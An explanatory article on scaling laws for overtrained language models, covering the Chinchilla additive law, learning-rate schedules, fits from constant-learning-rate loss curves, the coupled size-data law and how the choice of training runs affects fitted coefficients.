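# Estimating data scaling for overtrained language models from loss at a constant learning rate

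## Loss, overtraining and learning-rate schedules

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its error falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it on more text, and an equation describing this trend is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it. Forecasters use them to estimate how much further AI systems can improve with more computing power and data.

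The classic scaling laws are based mostly on models trained on a modest amount of text for their size. Many developers now train small models on a hundred times as much text as those laws recommend, where the old equations are less reliable and new experiments are expensive. Many training runs hold the learning rate constant for most of their length, and during that stretch loss follows a smooth curve as the amount of text grows. As a shortcut, some forecasters and developers fit an equation to that curve to estimate the benefit of more data.

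### Loss and the additive law

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent. If each token passes through the model only once, the training curve also gives a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text throughout training.

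Scaling laws typically use three quantities, which are N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model); D, the number of training tokens; and C, the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so C ≈ 6ND. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10 percent of this rule.

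Their paper is better known by the name of the model it introduced, Chinchilla, and it contains the most widely used scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula can be called an "additive law" because it adds separate terms for model size and data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. The table gives the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, next to a later correction.

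| Coefficient | Meaning | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss left with unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | scale of the size penalty | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | how fast the size penalty shrinks as N grows | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | scale of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| β | how fast the data penalty shrinks as D grows (the data exponent) | 0.28 | 0.366 |

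Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla scaling*. They recovered part of the original data from the published plots and refitted the same equation. The published coefficients fit those data poorly and were inconsistent with the 2022 paper's other results. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the equation put the optimal amount of data at 4.1 trillion tokens, while two other methods in the same paper gave 1.5 and 1.7 trillion.

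The two sets of coefficients give Chinchilla almost the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97 nats, but the data penalty accounts for 0.16 nats in the original fit and only 0.08 in the refit. A hundredfold increase in data would shrink the penalty to 28 percent of its current value with the lower exponent and to 19 percent with the higher one. Two equations can therefore give similar losses for an existing model but different predictions of how much more data would reduce its loss, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

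### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

A developer can use a fixed training budget C for a larger model or for more tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Under the additive law, this is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so a small percentage shift from parameters to tokens no longer lowers the loss. Since α and β are similar, the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of C, and their ratio stays roughly the same at every scale.

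Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that ratio from more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. Their estimate was about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. The estimate was a large correction at the time, because Gopher and GPT-3 had both been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

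The figure of 20 has since become a rule of thumb, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. The optimal ratio also varies with the data, the architecture and the fitting method. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute-optimal ratio for its own small models at 192 tokens per parameter on average. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes that model size as approximately compute-optimal by Meta's own scaling laws.

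A model is overtrained if it was trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, measure this with an overtraining factor, D/(20N). An overtrained model still improves slowly on new text with more training, unlike an overfitted model, which matches its training examples at the expense of new ones. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end.

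Developers overtrain because a smaller model takes less compute to serve, at about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with longer training. The longer training adds about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, but serving the smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10^22, so total compute falls by 17 percent. That percentage is approximate because it depends on the original Chinchilla coefficients, but if demand is high enough, the smaller model saves compute whatever their exact values.

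Meta (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is an overtraining factor of about 94. The company put the Chinchilla-optimal amount at around 200 billion tokens and reported that performance was still improving log-linearly at 15 trillion, meaning that each increase in the data by the same factor brought a similar gain. By the 6ND rule, the run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, somewhat more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23, for a model about one ninth of Chinchilla's size.

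The refitted equation predicts a loss of 2.02 nats for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.97 for Chinchilla. In use, the smaller model needs 16 billion operations per token, while Chinchilla needs 140 billion. The predicted losses are illustrative at best, because Meta used different text and a different tokenizer, and the additive law is less accurate this far from the runs used to fit it.

### How the learning rate changes during training

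At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software computes the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch. An algorithm called the optimizer then moves each parameter a little in roughly that direction. The learning rate sets how far it moves them.

A batch is a small sample of all text, so the update directions computed from it are noisy. A high learning rate moves the parameters toward good values quickly, but the noise then keeps them fluctuating around those values. With a low rate they settle, but progress is slow. Developers therefore usually start with a high rate and finish with a low one, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule.

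For years the usual choice was cosine decay. The rate climbs to its peak during a short warmup and then follows half a cosine wave down to a final value, typically a tenth of the peak. Leaving the warmup aside, the rate after n tokens of a run planned for T tokens is

rate(n) = peak × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πn/T))]

The formula includes the planned length T, which affects how a loss curve should be read. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 billion tokens and looks at the loss after 50 billion. The learning rate is then still 55 percent of its peak. In a run planned for 50 billion tokens, the rate would have dropped to 10 percent by that point and the parameters would have settled. The two models have the same size and have processed the same amount of text, but the one in the middle of its longer run has the higher loss, so its loss overstates the loss achievable with 50 billion tokens.

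Hoffmann and colleagues saw this effect when they trained each model size with four different planned lengths. At every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss was in its last 15 percent. They also argued that mid-run losses had distorted the results of the first large study of language-model scaling, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which used one schedule for all its models. Losses that are too high at small token counts make short training look worse than it is, and this contributed to the 2020 advice to put most extra compute into larger models. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling laws for particle physicists, lists two further causes, a different way of counting parameters and uneven tuning across the runs.

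The end of a cosine curve is misleading for a different reason, because much of the late improvement comes from the falling learning rate and won't continue past the planned end. Hägele and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) that the rate is by then generally too low for much further progress, and that raising it again causes a spike in the loss from which the run recovers slowly. To learn how the final loss depends on data under cosine decay, a researcher has to train a separate model from scratch for every token count.

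The warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD, removes this obstacle. It has three phases:

1. The learning rate rises from near zero to its peak over a short warmup.
2. It stays at the peak for most of the run.
3. It falls to zero or close to it over a short final stretch, often 10 to 20 percent of the run.

During the constant phase, training doesn't depend on when the run will end, so a developer can save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the optimizer's state) at any point and start a branch from it. Lowering the learning rate along that branch produces a finished model for that token count, while the main run continues from the same checkpoint at the full rate.

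A researcher who wants the final loss of one model at 100, 200, 300 and 400 billion tokens would need four cosine runs, totalling 1,000 billion tokens of training. With WSD and a decay over the last tenth, the main run goes to 360 billion tokens, with decay branches starting at 90, 180, 270 and 360 billion. The branches add 10, 20, 30 and 40 billion tokens, so the total is 460 billion.

The idea came from image models. To compare several training lengths without starting again each time, Zhai and colleagues, in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), tried schedules with a constant or slowly falling rate followed by a cooldown. They chose the slowly falling rate for their study, but still preferred ordinary linear decay when the training length was known beforehand. Hu and colleagues named WSD and popularized it in language modeling. In their tests on a model with 36 million parameters, a decay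 over 10 percent of the tokens was enough for the best results, but 2.5 percent was too short.

Branching is only useful if a branch ends up as good as a dedicated run, and the evidence for this is fairly strong for small models. Hägele and colleagues found an almost perfect match between the best cosine and the best constant-then-decay runs at 210 million parameters, for several training lengths. At 1 billion parameters, the two schedules also gave matching benchmark scores after 100 billion and 460 billion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, they could run only one short comparison of 12 billion tokens. The schedules matched there too, but such a short comparison can't settle much about long runs.

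### Reading the data exponent at a constant learning rate

Branching is a sound way to measure how much a model of a given size gains from more data. The learning rate is decayed at several token counts, and a curve is fitted through the final losses. Hu and colleagues did this for their 36-million-parameter model and found that a power law with a floor fitted better than an exponential. But every point on such a curve needs its own branch, and only someone with the checkpoints can train one. Outsiders usually have only a published plot of the main run.

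The substitute is to skip the branches. Hold N fixed, plot the constant-rate loss (the loss while the learning rate is still at its peak) against D, and fit

L = L0 + A·D^(−γ)

L0 is the level the curve flattens toward, and A sets the curve's height above that level. This A is a new constant that corresponds to B in the additive law. The last step is to take γ as the data exponent β.

The additive law makes this fit look reasonable. With N fixed, E + A/N^α is constant and only B/D^β changes, so the fitted L0 should equal that constant and γ should equal β. On logarithmic axes, the loss above L0 then falls along a straight line with slope −γ. If γ is 0.3, ten times as much data roughly halves the distance to L0. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) cautions that any such exponent describes only the models and the interval that were measured, and that a curve with a straight stretch in the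 middle behaves differently on either side of it.

To get from this γ to a forecast for finished models, possibly of other sizes, takes three further assumptions.

Users get the model after the learning rate has been decayed, so the decayed loss is the one that matters. The decay gain is the difference between the constant-rate loss and the decayed loss at the same token count. If the gain is the same everywhere along the curve, it lowers L0 and doesn't change γ. If it shrinks in exact proportion to the loss above L0, it changes A but still not γ. Other patterns can distort the slope. If the gain grows with training, finished models benefit more from extra tokens than the constant-rate curve suggests, and if it shrinks, they benefit less. The pattern has to be measured, because a plot of the constant phase alone doesn't show it.

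**A slope measured at one model size may not hold at others.** The additive law makes the slope the same at every size because N doesn't appear in its data term, but the additive law is itself only a choice of equation. *Predictable Scale* (2025) examined how much the loss changes when the amount of data grows by a fixed factor. At each model size, that change followed a clean power law in D, but the exponent varied with N. If this is true in general, a γ measured on an 8-billion-parameter model applies only to models of roughly that size, and using it to forecast the loss of a much larger model requires knowing how the exponent changes with N.

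The fit attributes every fall in the loss to additional tokens, so it assumes that the data and training settings stay the same along the curve. In practice, developers may switch to better text partway through a run or enlarge the batches. Larger batches average away some of the noise in each step and can act much like a lower learning rate. One of the MiniCPM models shows a sudden drop in loss because its batch size was increased, and someone who fitted a single curve across the drop would attribute the effect of the batch size to the data.

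Leaving the settings unchanged can also be a problem, because the best settings depend on how long the run will be. Everett and Qiu trained models of 51 to 253 million parameters with overtraining factors of up to 256. The best strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero, grew roughly as the square root of the overtraining factor. For the common optimizer AdamW, the best number of past updates to average over also grew, from 20 at a factor of 1 to 1,280 at a factor of 128. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the best learning rate fell as the token budget grew, at a fixed batch size and model size.

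A single run with constant settings is well tuned for at most one length, whereas a developer planning a longer run would normally retune. Data looks more valuable than it is if the settings suit the end of the loss curve, because the early losses are then too high, and less valuable than it is if they suit the early part, because the late losses are too high.

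## How well scaling laws fit overtrained models

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the additive law almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. The most direct way to test whether it also holds at several hundred or several thousand is to train many models to the end of their schedules and compare the final losses with the equation. This takes far more compute than reading a curve from one run, but every loss in such a study is a decayed loss, so a bad fit suggests a problem with the equation or the training settings, not with the use of constant-rate loss.

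### Predictions at a fixed number of tokens per parameter

The first large study of this kind, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), had the encouraging result given in its title. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They trained the four smallest sizes at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. For each ratio, they plotted the reducible loss (the loss minus E) against training compute on logarithmic axes.

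At each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, from 20 to 640, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute. More overtraining raised the loss at a given amount of compute but barely changed the exponent.

The additive law implies this pattern. Let M stand for the ratio D/N. Since C = 6ND, N equals √(C/6M) and D equals √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, substituting these into the additive law gives

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η), with η = α/2

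The constants a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. M appears only inside the bracket, which sets the height of the line. The slope depends only on η.

To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted its four constants to five small runs. Four of these used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was an 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, or about 640 tokens per parameter. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. On validation text from C4, the prediction was within 0.7 percent of the measured loss. The error was also 0.7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the compute-optimal ratio.

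Forecasts of data scaling concern only a small part of the total loss, so an error of 0.7 percent of the total matters. With the published coefficients, the predicted loss of the overtrained model is about 2.5 nats, which makes the error about 0.018 nats. The equation attributes about 0.16 nats of the loss to finite data, and doubling the data would remove only about 0.03 nats of that. The error is therefore more than half the predicted reduction from doubling the data.

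Other predictions in the same study were less accurate. When Gadre and colleagues measured the overtrained model on text from RedPajama instead of C4, their prediction was off by 15.4 percent, with the model doing better than predicted. They suspect that the 900-billion-token training run included near-copies of some test passages. Their predictions were also poor for models trained on C4 and tested on code.

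The fitted coefficients also imply a compute-optimal ratio of 3 to 7 tokens per parameter, depending on the training text, but the measured losses put the best ratios between 10 and 80. The fit predicted total loss well even though it seems to have the wrong balance between model size and data. Any estimate of the value of more data depends on that balance, so predicting total loss well is weak evidence that the data exponent is right.

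In the same experiments, the average error over 17 benchmark tasks fell predictably as loss fell, so a loss forecast can also help estimate a model's broad ability. For the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model, the predicted average error was within 3.6 percent of the measured value. Individual tasks were much harder to predict, with prediction errors of up to 80 percent for the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

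### How the coefficients change when longer runs are included

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, going to higher ratios of tokens to parameters. Only the smallest size reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 370-million-parameter model stopped at 1,000, the sizes between 750 million and 2.5 billion stopped at 250 or 500, and the largest had a single run at 20. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, they also found nearly parallel lines of loss against compute.

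They then fitted the additive law several times, adding longer runs each time. The table shows how the coefficients changed. The last column, calculated from those coefficients, gives the predicted fall in loss when a 150-million-parameter model goes from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. It is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

| Runs included in the fit | α | β | E | Predicted fall in loss (nats) |
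|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| all runs, up to 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.34 |

The data exponent nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but the predicted benefit falls by about 40 percent. The longer runs also raise the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, so the equation leaves less loss for data to remove. Quoting a data exponent without E and the coefficient B can therefore mislead readers about how valuable data is.

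Sardana and colleagues found that a scaling law fitted to runs at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates the benefit of very long training. They also reported that none of their fits described the longest 150-million-parameter runs well, even when the fits included those runs. They suspected that the additive law isn't flexible enough to describe small and large models together at such high ratios.

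Their evidence on this point was limited. They used one learning rate for each model size, whatever the length of the run. Because of computing problems, the run at 10,000 tokens per parameter used batches six times as large as those in the other runs with the same model size. These settings could explain some of the misfit. Also, 47 runs are not many for estimating five coefficients that can partly compensate for one another.

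### Systematic errors in the additive law

Two groups tested the suspicion much more thoroughly in August 2026. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) compared scaling laws on two grids of training runs. The first was the 404 runs behind *Predictable Scale*, which trained models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters on 1 to 512 billion tokens. The second was the group's own 134 runs, which trained models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The smallest of these models reached about 2,400 tokens per parameter.

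The additive law was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by up to several percent at the corners. The errors had one sign in two diagonally opposite corners and the opposite sign in the other two. Random noise would not produce this pattern, but a mismatch of this kind would be expected if the benefit of data depends on model size, because the additive law has no term for that dependence.

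The mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, measures how the benefit of an extra token changes as the model grows. It is exactly zero in any additive law, whatever the exponents. Videau and colleagues estimated it on the first grid without assuming a scaling law. They fitted a small polynomial to the runs around each point and read the mixed derivative from the coefficient of the product of size and data.

The estimates were nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that larger models gain more from extra data. The effect is modest and easy to miss over a narrow range of model sizes. At a given token count, the slope of the loss with respect to data grew roughly as N^0.07, so a model ten times as large gained about 17 percent more from the same additional tokens.

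The sign of the mixed derivative also indicates the direction of the additive law's error. The real loss should be higher than an additive fit predicts when model size and data are out of balance, as with a small model trained on a lot of text, and lower when both are small or both are large. The additive law would then underestimate the loss of strongly overtrained models and exaggerate the benefit of training longer, as Sardana and colleagues found.

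Videau and colleagues propose a coupled law, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the coupled law is the additive law. The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues also had an outer power, but that power was tied to the inner exponents, whereas all three exponents are free in the coupled law.

To see the effect of k, suppose that k is 0.5, the data term is 9 and the size term is 16, in arbitrary units. The loss above E is then √25 = 5. Unlimited data would reduce it to √16 = 4, so the shortage of data adds 1 unit of loss. For a model so large that its size term is zero, the loss above E is √9 = 3, and the same shortage adds all 3 units. Under the additive law, the shortage would add the same amount to both models' losses.

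The coupled law's predicted loss always falls as N or D grows. A more obvious fix, adding a term containing both N and D to the additive law, would lose this property. The term would need a negative coefficient to make the mixed derivative negative. With the exponents that fit the first grid, it would eventually outweigh the ordinary size term for large models trained on little data, and the equation would predict that making the model larger increases its loss.

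On both grids, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, far from 1. The next table shows the average error of the two laws on runs left out of the fit, as a percentage of the measured loss.

| Runs left out of the fit | First grid, additive | First grid, coupled | Second grid, additive | Second grid, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random runs inside the grid | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
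| larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| more tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The third row matters most for overtraining, and there the coupled law cuts the error by more than half on both grids. The last row is less conclusive, because it includes just seven runs from the first grid and three from the second, and the coupled law is hardly better on the first grid.

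The additive law explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss inside the grid, but this was little indication of its errors outside the grid. The errors were much larger when Videau and colleagues fitted the laws only to runs that used little compute, meaning small models at many training lengths and short runs at many model sizes. For the most distant runs, the additive law was then off by 9.8 percent on the first grid and 14.6 percent on the second, while the coupled law was off by 1.5 and 1.2 percent. Forecasters who have only low-compute runs are in a similar position.

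The second group reached the same conclusion with different training text and a different schedule. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens for OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that develops open language models. They used a WSD schedule and ran a full decay for every token count in the analysis. For each combination of model size and token count, they tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and kept the lowest loss.

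The fit excluded the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose losses were then predicted from the smaller models. The root-mean-square error was 0.0174 with the additive law and 0.0056 with the coupled law, and the best k was about 0.41. As expected, when the token count rose, small models did progressively worse than the additive law predicted and large models did progressively better.

*Predictable Scale* had found a year earlier that the data exponent varies with model size, and it expresses this with a different equation, called Farseer. Farseer also lets the coefficient of the data term vary, and has nine fitted constants. In Videau and colleagues' main comparison, it predicted runs with more tokens less accurately than even the additive law, with errors above 4 percent on both grids. Those errors may be due more to the difficulty of fitting nine constants than to the equation itself. When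 they used Farseer's original fitting procedure, it matched the coupled law on this test.

The strength of the coupling varies between sets of runs. Videau and colleagues found k between 0.77 and 0.90 on a grid of models trained on computer code and on the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. On the Chinchilla data, the coupled and additive laws were about equally accurate. The coupled law had a slightly lower error for runs with more tokens (0.51 percent against 0.63 percent) and a slightly higher error for larger models (1.28 percent against 1.16 percent). The additive law described the data it was based on reasonably well, and its failures became clear on newer and more extensive grids.

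The choice of law also affects which models count as overtrained. Both laws have the same condition for the compute-optimal split, because raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum, but their fitted constants differ. On the first grid, the additive law extrapolates to a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, while the coupled law and two estimates directly from the measured losses give 20 to 40. On the second grid, the coupled law instead predicts that the best ratio rises with compute. The usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore an uncertain baseline for measuring overtraining at large scale.

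### Why both findings can be true

Most of the apparent conflict between the 2024 and 2026 results comes from the direction in which the researchers extrapolated. Gadre and colleagues increased compute while holding the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, which scales N and D by the same factor. Their overtrained test model had about 130 times as many parameters as the one overtrained model in the fit but only twice its ratio, so the prediction mainly tested extrapolation in size.

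Loss is also regular along these diagonals in the later data. Videau and colleagues grouped runs from the first grid into 14 ratios of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each ratio. A separate power law for each ratio predicted the losses of the held-out runs with an average error of 0.99 percent. For the highest ratios, between 56 and 158 tokens per parameter, the error was 0.86 percent. The additive law, fitted to all the ratios together, had errors of 2.34 percent overall and 1.94 percent at the highest ratios, so its weakness is in relating losses at different ratios.

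The additive law also has problems with models that are not overtrained. In this test, its error was largest (3.47 percent) at ordinary ratios of 10 to 40. The saddle may explain this, since a diagonal at a balanced ratio runs from the corner with small models and little data to the corner with large models and a lot of data.

The parallel lines are also compatible with both laws. If α and β are equal and the ratio is fixed, the sum inside the coupled law shrinks as C^(−η), so the reducible loss shrinks as C^(−kη). This exponent is the same at every ratio, so the coupled law also gives parallel lines. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar regularity up to even higher ratios. Their compute exponent fell until about 50 tokens per parameter and then stayed nearly constant up to 1,700. These results support power-law behavior at a fixed ratio, but they can't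 show that size and data contribute separately.

The studies disagree less than it appears because they measure error differently. The 0.7 percent in the 2024 study is the error for one run on one validation text, and the same run had an error of 15.4 percent on another text. The 1.98 percent in the 2026 study is an average over many runs. A developer choosing between two training recipes might accept an error of 1 or 2 percent, but someone estimating the effect of more data on an overtrained model might not, because the error can be larger than the effect.

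Training a given model for longer keeps N fixed while D grows, so D/N rises with every token instead of staying constant as it does along a diagonal. A constant-rate curve from a single run follows this path, and the additive law has shown consistent errors in this direction. If the coupled law is more accurate, the slope of that curve also no longer measures β directly.

### What causes the errors

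Coupling between model size and data is the best-supported description of the errors. The evidence includes an estimate of the mixed derivative that assumes no particular law, better predictions on three grids of runs, and agreement between two separate groups. Coupling is also intuitively plausible, because a small model has less capacity to store the rarer patterns that additional text contains. But the coupled law describes a pattern in the losses without explaining its cause, and other causes could produce a similar pattern.

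Poor tuning is one possible explanation. If a team chooses its training settings at 20 tokens per parameter and uses them everywhere, the settings will become less suitable as the ratio moves away from 20 in either direction. Losses will then be too high for small models trained on much data and for large models trained on little, the same two cases in which a negative mixed derivative raises the loss. Bad settings could therefore look like coupling. Gadre and colleagues tuned only at 20 tokens per parameter. Videau and colleagues warn that tuning choices can alter the apparent interaction, for example by dampening it, and that these choices partly explain why the strength of the coupling varies between datasets.

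Everett and Qiu found that the best settings can change with training length. They compared four optimizers, trying several learning rates for each one at every model size and training length. At the compute-optimal length, all four did better with a linear decay of the learning rate to zero. At 8 and 32 times that length, all four did better with a cosine decay to zero. They also tuned how many past updates three of the optimizers average over. Tuning this number instead of fixing it helped most in the shortest and longest runs and made little difference in between. A fixed value would therefore bend the curve of loss against data even if the underlying relationship were a perfect power law.

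The ranking of the optimizers also changed with training length. Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, was among the best in short runs. ADANA, a relative of AdamW, averages over a growing number of past updates as training proceeds. At twice the compute-optimal length, ADANA needed about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss, but it overtook Muon in the longest runs. It also gained steadily on AdamW. Increasing ADANA's data tenfold was equivalent to increasing AdamW's data by a factor of about 14 to 16.

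A measured data exponent therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not only on the text or the type of model. Improving the optimizer can change how quickly the benefit of data declines. However, Everett and Qiu worked with very small models. They trained only the 51-million-parameter model to 256 times the compute-optimal length, and they stopped the 253-million-parameter model at 8 times.

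However, poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of the coupling. Ajroldi and colleagues chose the best learning rate and batch size for every model size and token count, and their value of k was still about 0.41. Videau and colleagues also adjusted both settings in their grid, using a formula based on model size and data. But they kept weight decay and the length of the optimizer's memory fixed, and Ajroldi and colleagues searched over only the learning rate and batch size, so these other settings may still account for some of the effect.

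Chen and colleagues argue that learning rate and batch size are not the main reason progress slows in long runs, because bad settings usually hurt from the beginning. This is a fair point about settings that are bad at every run length, but it does not cover the problem that Everett and Qiu documented, where settings that suit a short run become worse as the run gets longer.

Chen and colleagues instead emphasize redundant data and the imbalance between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, and they too found that losses in long runs were higher than the earlier part of training suggested. The additive law's predictions were off by 0.76 percent at 5 billion tokens and by 2.45 percent at 500 billion. A modified law, which multiplies the size and data penalties by correction factors that grow during training, reduced the error at 500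 billion tokens to 0.16 percent, but its error at 5 billion was slightly higher than the original law's, at 0.89 percent.

These numbers are evidence that the additive law is incomplete, but not that redundancy is the cause. The evidence for redundancy comes from separate experiments, in which Chen and colleagues grouped similar documents into clusters and calculated a density score that is higher when the documents are more alike. The Pile, a large public collection of text, scored 0.64, and a version filtered to reduce redundancy scored 0.47. As models received more data, their improvement slowed more sharply if the text was denser.

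That comparison was of task performance, not loss, and filtering can change a collection's topics and quality as well as its redundancy. The accompanying theory is also loose. In the published formula for redundant text, the information gain falls as samples are added, which makes sense for the gain from each new sample, but the next step treats it as the total gain from all samples.

A more basic problem with redundancy as an explanation for the saddle is that it should flatten the loss curve for models of every size, because later text would add little that is new. An additive law could absorb most of this flattening by changing its data term. But Ajroldi and colleagues found that as data increased, small models fell behind the additive prediction while large models moved ahead of it. Redundancy alone would not cause this unless it affected small and large models very differently.

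Near-copies of the test passages in the training text can also affect the measured loss. A longer run includes more of them, so its test loss falls further than the equation predicts. Gadre and colleagues explain their 15.4 percent error this way. Sardana and colleagues made only one pass through their training data, so deliberate repetition cannot explain their results, though near-duplicates within the text might.

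Redundancy probably affects how useful a given collection of data is, but it probably doesn't cause most of the interaction between model size and data. Separating real coupling from poor tuning is harder. Researchers would need to run a grid of experiments, tuning weight decay, optimizer memory, learning rate and batch size for every combination of model size and data. If k stayed near 0.4 on such a grid, poor tuning would no longer be a plausible explanation.

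## What the loss curve of one model can identify

The fitted data exponent can be wrong even when every loss in a study comes from a well-tuned run with a fully decayed learning rate. Some combinations of model size and token count give almost no information about the data term, so the choice of runs matters too.

### Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters

Many developers train all the models in a scaling study at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. Model size and data then grow together, and the losses can't show which of the two was responsible for an improvement. If D = kN, the additive law becomes

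L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

When α and β are equal, the two penalties merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

The runs determine the sum in brackets, but infinitely many pairs of A and B give the same sum. Suppose that both exponents are 0.35 and that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss 0.53 nats above E. One fit might attribute 0.28 nats to model size and 0.25 to data, and another 0.41 to size and 0.12 to data. Both fits predict the same loss for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But training the same model on 100 times as much data reduces the part of the loss attributed to data to a fifth of its value. The first fit therefore predicts an improvement of 0.20 nats, and the second only 0.10.

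In practice α and β differ a little, which helps the fit separate A from B, but only slightly. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* using the condition number, which compares the best-determined combination of A and B with the worst-determined one. At a condition number of 100, the worst combination is ten times as uncertain as the best. For runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between α and β. With 14 model sizes and the gap of 0.06 from the original Chinchilla fit, it is between 1,000 and 10,000.

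The remedy is to train at ratios that are far apart. Researchers can check their planned ratios before training with a test from Kricheli and colleagues, which is based on how much k^(−β) varies across those ratios. With a target condition number of 100, 13 of the 24 published designs they tested failed, including three that used only one ratio. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily, but the MiniCPM runs ranged only from 10 to 60 and failed. This is a reason to be wary of the MiniCPM study's estimate that 192 tokens per parameter is optimal.

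A fit that fails the test can still be useful. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their split between size and data is weakly determined, but their predictions may still be good near the training runs. Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients. For a design that passes, Kricheli and colleagues suggest 20 runs divided equally between ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail the simple test, although a more exact calculation for ten of their own model sizes gives an acceptable condition number of 80.

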